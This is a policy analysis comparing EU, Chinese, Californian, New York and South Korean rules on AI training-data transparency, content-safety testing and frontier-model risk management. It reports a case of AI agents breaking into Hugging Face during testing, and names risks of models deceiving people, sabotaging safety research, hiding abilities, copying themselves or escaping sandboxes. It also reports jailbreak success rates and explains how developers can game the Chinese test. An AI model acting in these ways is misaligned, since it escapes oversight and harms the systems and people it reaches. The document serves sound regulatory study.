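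The EU's training summaries more directly test whether a legal duty changes this. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the Commission's template into 242 checks, weighted by importance and each scored as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, they found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for its Phi-4 model, scored 33% and 25%.

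OpenAI and Google had by then published only very brief descriptions of their data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggested that this was because the Commission could not yet enforce the duty, although the duty already applied.

Events since then support that explanation. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and five days later the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a large increase in published summaries. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, now lists 80 summaries in its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with another 46 models that appear to need one. Some of the growth came from new releases, but companies that had published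 nothing in January, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had also begun to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August.

The quality of published summaries has lagged behind their number. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness, while several from small or public projects have an A or A+. The grading method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory, so the grades don't show whether a summary complies with the law. They can also be too generous. Bria, an image-model company, scored well partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

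The specific omissions are better evidence than the grades. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers named Common Crawl without identifying the version, so nobody could check which pages that version contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

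Two studies of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, covered many developers besides the big companies. One of them, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), searched more than 4.2 million documentation pages for models, datasets and demo applications. Two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, referred to the AI Act. Of the 1,012 that described models, 94% contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to users.

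The tiny percentage is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it seems, because most models on the platform are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. Epoch AI had confirmed only 201 models above the EU's indicative threshold in mid-2025. If every one of their pages had cited the Act, they would still have made up about 0.01% of the two million model pages in the study. The search also missed developers who complied without naming the Act, or who did so on their own websites. However, the study does show that a claim of compliance on Hugging Face usually comes with little evidence that anyone could check.

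Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the platform in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, compared with about two-thirds of all models in Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' data. About 75% of the 500 had safety-related fields, but only 21% had an acceptable-use policy. The number of safety-related terms in a card depended on who had made the model and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it, so user demand does not seem to produce better documentation.

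Term counts are a poor guide to content. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". These sections seldom described the tests behind the warning or the conditions in which safeguards failed. Many cards also did not disclose when a developer had trained its model on another model's output, so downstream developers could not tell which faults their products might have inherited.

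None of these studies measured whether disclosure made anyone safer or helped anyone enforce a right, but they contain hints that documentation duties can change behaviour. The Apertus team accepted the faults that Blankvoort and colleagues had found and said it would address them in its next summary. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said on Hugging Face that they had retired them partly in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements. Whether retiring the models was a benefit depends on how useful they still were.

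### Trade secrets and rights holders

Developers object that disclosure gives away valuable work. Much of a model's advantage over others comes from how its developer chose, cleaned and mixed the data, and a rival could copy a published method without paying for the experiments behind it. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

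The Commission replies that its template does not reveal how developers prepare their training data. The public sees broad size ranges and the main sources, but not the proportions or filtering methods, and the more sensitive documentation goes only to authorities that must keep it confidential. This answers most of the objection. Some of what companies still withhold is hard to justify as secret. A crawler normally gives its name to every website it visits, and knowing which version of Common Crawl a developer used reveals little about what it did with the data. There is a stronger case for withholding a ranked list of domains, since it would show competitors which sites passed the developer's filters.

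Rights holders complain that even a complete summary is too coarse to use. A regional newspaper, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on its articles. If the articles were in a large public dataset, the summary names the dataset and the newspaper can search it. If the developer's own crawler collected them, the summary lists the newspaper's domain only if it is among the top 10% of domains by amount of content. If a data broker supplied them, the summary may give only a general description of the dataset.

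The European Commission says a list of individual works would go beyond the summary that the Act requires. It argues that the summary still lets rights holders judge what types of content a developer used and how far the developer respected the conditions for data mining. For domains that the summary does not list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular site.

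That would be a reasonable compromise if providers followed it, but they don't have to answer such requests, and the AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. A newspaper outside the top tenth therefore depends on the developer's goodwill, or on a lawsuit, to find out whether its work was used. The domain list that should help larger publishers was missing from every summary the AI Accountability Lab had found by August. Enforcing the existing template would help them more than a stricter one that developers also left incomplete. To help small publishers and individual authors, the Commission would have to make replies compulsory, which would probably require amending the Act.

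## Minimum quality and content standards

A developer could meet every disclosure duty described so far with a model that often gives wrong or offensive answers. China has gone further by requiring at least 90% of a model's raw answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The requirement is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard set by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and usually known as GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at public services that could sway or mobilise people.

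The T in the number marks a recommended standard, which does not bind anyone directly. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice, because developers submit evidence of compliance when they apply to launch a service.

### From training data to answers

Before a provider collects data from a source, such as a website, a data seller or an open dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not use any of that source, including the acceptable material. The provider repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it has kept. In a final check, people must examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% of them clean. Software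 must also check a sample of at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% of that sample clean. The manual check matters more, because a developer that uses the same software to filter and check its data will pass the software check almost automatically.

These data rules are probably the hardest part of the standard to enforce. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data and respect intellectual property were difficult to apply, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. In April 2024, Alibaba asked for lighter controls on training data and more reliance on controls over output.

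Annotators label data or rate answers so that a model learns what a good or safe answer looks like. The provider must train and test them, and only those who pass may do the work. Annotators may not review their own labels. The provider must check a sample of each batch of ordinary labels and discard the whole batch if the sample contains illegal content. A reviewer must approve every label used to train the model to be safe.

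The 90% mark applies to the model's direct output, before other software alters or blocks it. A chat service therefore can't reach the mark by putting a filter between the model and the user, although the standard also requires filters. China's law covers services, but this part of the standard regulates the model itself. The model must also refuse questions that are plainly extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

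### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups:

- Violations of "socialist core values" (eight risks). These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and false and harmful information.
- Discrimination (nine risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health.
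- Commercial violations (five risks), such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
- Violations of other people's rights (seven risks), such as endangering their health, defaming them or exposing their personal information.
- Failures in sensitive services (two risks). In fields such as medicine, counselling and finance, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones both count.

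Information in any of the first four groups counts as "illegal and unhealthy" and can rule out a data source. Much of the list would be familiar to a company that moderates content in Europe or America, except for the political items. Some of these are broad enough to include accurate criticism; for example, a truthful account of a famine or a massacre could count as harming the national image.

Testing also focuses most on the first two groups. Each of their 17 risks needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the other 14 risks. The provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second, but the other groups have no minimum. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 2024 draft as mainly an effort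 to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

### How providers run the test

Under the method in Appendix B, the provider writes three question banks that cover every language and type of output its service supports, and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
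|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, manual check | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Safe answers, software check | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its question bank must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on those subjects.

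The standard sets the 90% mark in its main text but gives the refusal rates only in the appendix, which is for reference. In practice, regulators often want more. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise.

The method has a weakness in that it sets no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism. A model that answered all 50 unsafely and everything else safely would score 97.5%. It could fail every question on four risks, each with 50 questions, and still score 90%. An average may be adequate for rude or biased answers, where the harm builds up over many conversations, but it is a poor guide to risks where one bad answer can do serious damage.

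### How often a model would pass

A sample of 1,000 questions gives only an estimate of a model's true pass rate, meaning the share of safe answers it would give over an endless supply of similar questions. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent of one another, the number of safe answers X follows a binomial distribution. The chance of passing is the chance that X is at least 900:

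P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed from k = 900 to k = 1,000

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 answers are safe. A model with a true rate of 88% would give 880 safe answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10.3. The pass mark is almost two standard deviations above that average, so the model would seldom reach it.

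| True pass rate | Expected safe answers | Standard deviation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 880 | 10.3 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 900 | 9.5 | 52.7% |
| 92% | 920 | 8.6 | 99.0% |

The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish a model with a true rate of 88% from one at 92%. A model at exactly 90% has roughly even odds of passing a single check, and a developer that wants a 95% chance needs a true rate of about 91.5%. But a model must pass both the manual and the software check. If the two samples were independent and people and software judged alike, a model at 90% would have about a 28% chance of passing both. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that truly refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would reach the 95% mark about one time in ten.

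The developer usually runs the test, which matters much more than chance. The standard doesn't limit how many samples the developer may draw, and a model that answers 88% of questions safely would pass at least once in 25 attempts about half the time. The developer also writes the questions. In a bank of 2,000, that model would fail 240. Replacing 60 of those with questions it answers safely would raise its share of safe answers to 91% and its chance of passing on a single attempt to almost 90%. Providers may hire an outside tester, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had. The regulator's own tests before launch are the main check on developers' testing.

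NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of questions can matter, although it measured ability, not safety. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body. On the benchmarks the Chinese developer DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, V4 was about level with an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of the benchmarks, so the difference seems to come from which tests each side used.

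### Accuracy and reliability

There is no pass mark for accuracy in general. The provider must use "technical measures" to make answers better match what the user wants, contain fewer errors and agree more closely with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Under the heading of reliability, it must improve the format and usefulness of answers. An assessor checks that the provider's technical plans include such measures and does not have to count errors.

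China's 2023 draft of the Interim Measures, reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required generated content to be "true and accurate". No language model could have complied, since all of them sometimes produce false statements. After criticism, China softened this in the final version to a requirement to take effective measures to improve accuracy, as the International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services* explains.

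Accuracy counts toward the 90% score through the fifth group of risks. But the question bank needs only 20 questions on gross inaccuracy and 20 on useless answers, so together they can make up as little as 2% of the score.

EU law sets no minimum accuracy for general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but that duty applies to the product, not the underlying model, and the Act sets no numerical minimum. A developer would not break the EU's rules for general-purpose models merely because its model invented a fifth of its legal citations.

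A model that is right 95% of the time is good enough to suggest films but dangerous if it calculates drug doses, so a single minimum accuracy standard would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other. Chinese regulators faced the same difficulty and did not make the general duty strict. Published error rates for particular tasks would help buyers more than a legal minimum.

China may yet measure accuracy more directly. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had begun building a benchmark covering false answers and data leaks.

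### What changed from the 2024 document

The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. That document already contained the 5% limit on data sources, the 31 risks, the 90% mark and the same question bank sizes. The national standard has higher status and sets out in much more detail how an assessor should check each requirement. It also adds a duty to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

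Providers no longer have to assess their chip supply chain or have three senior people sign their self-assessment. They can also choose how many banned prompts lead to a suspension, which TC260-003 had set at three in a row or five in a day. Another deleted clause required anyone building on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. According to Bit Wise, some readers read the clause as a ban on foreign models such as Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough.

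The standard also drops a clause on long-term risks. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The immediate loss was small, because TC260-003 set no test for any of these. But the new standard's 31 risks don't include them, apart from a general item for other content that the law prohibits. A model could therefore score 100% on the Chinese test and still have some ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. NIST found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in doing this.

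### Safety, quality or censorship

The scores that providers report to the regulator are not public, but researchers have run similar tests. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 prompts based on TC260-003's list of risks and tried them on seven Chinese models in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, and the last column is a simple average of the four groups. The figures for the two DeepSeek models are their Chinese-language results.

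| Model | Core values | Discrimination | Commercial | Others' rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Hunyuan | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Moonshot | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Doubao | 7.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.8 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 26.6 |

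If the national limit of 10% applied to these averages, four models would pass and three would fail. This is only a rough guide to how they would do officially, because the questions were different, other AI models did most of the grading, and the researchers left out the fifth group, which takes specialist knowledge to judge.

All seven models did better on core values than on discrimination, although Qwen-Max's margin was tiny. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and found a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 identified risky content correctly 71% of the time overall, but only 50% for discrimination. Developers may work hardest on the subjects where the state is strictest. Political prompts may also be easier to recognise.

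Some models do much worse when users try to get around their refusals with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. When Ying and colleagues added common jailbreaks to their prompts, DeepSeek-V3, which would have narrowly passed on plain questions, gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories. Hunyuan did so only 1.9% of the time on average, so the failure isn't inevitable. The official test would not reveal this difference, because it uses question banks and does not require jailbreak attempts.

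American testers got a similar result. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. NIST is part of a government that treats DeepSeek as a rival, and in its announcement the commerce secretary warns against relying on foreign AI. But Chinese testers have found problems too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2025 test of the coding safety of 15 Chinese models, in which CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack.

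The 90% test is therefore a reasonable measure of how a model responds to the ordinary questions most users ask, but a weak measure of safety against someone trying to misuse it. Chinese services have other defences, including input filters and account suspensions, but these offer no protection once an attacker has downloaded the model.

There is strong evidence that Chinese models censor political content, but it doesn't show that this standard is the cause. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. It gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the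 time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu considered whether training data or weaker technology could explain the gap. The gap narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, and the difference between Chinese and English prompts was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. These results make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation produced it. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, before even TC260-003, so the study is better evidence about China's wider censorship rules than about the 90% mark.

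Later tests confirm the pattern and show that it varies strongly with language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, released in November 2025, gave answers that agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The effects can also reach beyond Chinese politics. According to the think tank CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek hid key information and inserted Chinese propaganda in answers about Estonian security.

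The scoring gives developers little reason to avoid refusals, which contain none of the 31 risks, or evasive answers, which will usually pass too. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals should discourage them, but it applies to questions the developer has selected. DeepSeek could refuse a third of Pan and Xu's questions and still comply if its own question bank contained easier ones. The lower quality sometimes affects people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

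The single score mixes protections that most countries would want with political controls that many would reject. A foreign company considering a Chinese model can't tell from a score of 95% whether the failures were slanders or frank answers about Tiananmen Square. It could learn much more from separate scores for the five groups, which developers could produce with almost no extra work because the question banks already have to cover each risk.

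## Risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable models

A model that passes China's content test could still help someone attack a power grid. The EU, South Korea and the American states address that kind of danger by regulating how developers of the most capable models manage risk. None of these laws defines how much risk is acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, and the laws differ mainly in how much of its reasoning a regulator sees and whether the regulator can object.

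### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four extra duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires up-to-date evaluation methods, including adversarial testing, and extends the security duty to the model's physical infrastructure. It does not specify particular tests or set a maximum level of risk.

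One chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter in full. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. In 2025 xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any part of the Code.

The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier, which matters because the process is demanding.

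### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a coding model and wants to sell it in the EU. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them.

The company starts with a safety framework. For each major risk, it normally defines tiers of capability, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the current model. For example, under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capability is "high" if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is "critical" if the model could develop working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help.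 A company with no framework could adapt a template from METR, a research group that tests models. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the Code.

The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

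Next, the company identifies the risks. It has to search for risks of its own model, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, but the Code always requires it to consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

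It then writes scenarios for each. In one cyber scenario, a criminal gang with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write ransomware. In another, the model might break into a system its user never meant to touch while working as an agent on an ordinary task.

The Code accepts many evaluation methods, including question sets, simulated tasks, and "uplift" studies that compare people working with and without the model. Testers must try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, so they may need extra tools and computing power. They may also need a version with few or no safeguards, because a short test of the public version would mostly measure how often the model refuses. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

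The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the model with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, later improvements, and safeguards that users find ways around.

The margin matters because a small number of tests can miss attacks that rarely succeed. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain kind of network on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails all 20 test attempts is about 67% (0.98^20). But an attacker who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

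If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suitable safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and giving the strongest abilities only to vetted customers. OpenAI used several of these in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, Fortune (2026) reported, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It also lets users of its Codex coding agent choose which websites the agent can visit in each project.

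Most of these safeguards fail if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. The Code therefore requires the company to decide which attackers it is defending against, including at least insiders and a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The company must defend against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to try, though it would have good reason to expect this if its model could automate attacks. It must keep track of every copy of the weights, encrypt them and limit who can reach them. It must also guard against the model copying itself to outside systems. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from all these security measures.

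The company must also have independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already qualifies as a safe reference. The second applies if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It can then proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can test a leading model's cyber abilities well. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules.

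Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report first. The company does not have to wait for approval. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

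These steps may also affect people outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the Code's safeguards apply to the model itself, so a signatory will find it cheaper to use them worldwide than to build a separate European version. They also cite a counter-argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. In the cyber example, the first argument seems stronger for refusal training and weight security, while the second seems stronger for model reports.

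### California, New York and South Korea

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law does not specify any test or require the use of outside evaluators.

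California's definition of catastrophic risk is also much narrower than the EU's list. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or evaded the control of its developer or user.

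On a plain reading, the definition in California's SB 53 leaves out the ransomware gang. If people direct the attack and the model only helps them, the model has not acted without human oversight, and the clause about expert help covers only weapons. The definition would cover a model that carried out the attack by itself, if the damage was large enough. A developer may still assess the help its model gives human hackers, as OpenAI does, but the definition apparently doesn't require it.

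New York's amended law uses the same definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Both states also require a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models the company uses internally. A California developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

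A bigger difference may be the broad rulemaking power that New York's Department of Financial Services will have from January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could use it to specify how much detail a framework needs. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it will require a yearly independent audit (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

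Under Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company whose system meets the compute threshold and the other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article does not list particular risks or require a public framework, so the details depend largely on the ministry's instructions.

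| Question | EU, under the Code | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a written framework? | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Yes, published | The company needs a risk management system |
| Does the law cover help for human hackers? | Yes, for large-scale attacks | Apparently not | The article lists no specific risks |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Usually | No, but the company discloses their role | Not under the article |
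| Who sees the risk assessment? | The AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | The public in summary | The ministry |

### Obeying a policy and reaching a level of safety

SB 53 requires each developer to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. One company might promise not to release a model that can break into a poorly defended office network, while another promises only not to release one that can shut down a national grid. If both release models that can break into office networks but not shut down grids, the first company has broken the law and the second has not, although their models are equally dangerous. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

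The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 came closer to setting a required level of safety. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but a company could not have avoided the ban by writing a weak policy. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the amended law omits the ban.

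The EU's rules fall in between. A company chooses its own tiers, but it must justify them, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Article 55 also requires the company to reduce systemic risks regardless of what its framework contains. The company that worried only about national grids could therefore follow its own policy and still break EU law. This is the EU's main advantage over California, but it works only if the Commission is willing to tell a leading developer that its limits are too high. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has little enforcement record to judge by.

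### What published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' own safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn from established risk management practice in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, covered how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises itself to do this. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or state the capability level at which they would stop development.

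A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. If the EU's "state-of-the-art" requirement is judged by comparing companies with one another, it could push most of them to improve considerably, but it would not bring them up to the standard of older dangerous industries.

The low scores call for some caution. Aviation regulators can count crashes and failed parts over decades, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks on power grids. A demand for a numerical risk tolerance may therefore produce a number based on very little evidence. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises. Laws such as SB 53, which make the promises enforceable, give companies a reason to promise less than they plan to do.

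Comparisons of actual testing are a little more encouraging for the leading companies and worse for the rest. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven developers in summer 2025 and gave the highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

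### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early public dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

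OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it acknowledged the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI said in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision.

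OpenAI's reading is plausible, since a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But the company clarified the safety rule in the same document that announced a release the rule might have covered, which is uncomfortable. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a sincere misreading would not automatically be a defence. A court would still have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant.

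The dispute was also about what OpenAI had promised, with little argument over whether the release was dangerous. What the company promised is the right question under California's law, and more precise frameworks would make it easier to answer. Singer and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices that California has to make early. But if the state required more detail without setting minimum content, companies might make precise but weak promises.

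Detecting a breach is also difficult. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Midas Project's complaint fits that description because it relied on documents OpenAI had published, and it would have been harder to make against a company that disclosed less.

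### Immature tests and models that recognise them

Critics also doubt that anyone can measure these risks accurately enough for the tiers to be meaningful. Cyber tests usually run on simulated networks that are simpler than real ones, so a model's success may overstate the danger. A failure may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. The Code requires testers to address both problems, but it cannot specify how to convert a test score into the probability of real harm, such as a hospital losing its records.

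Testing can cause the harm it is meant to measure, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Code also applies during development, requiring smaller evaluations at set points before release and measures such as sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model. But models good enough at hacking to need this testing are also the most likely to escape a sandbox.

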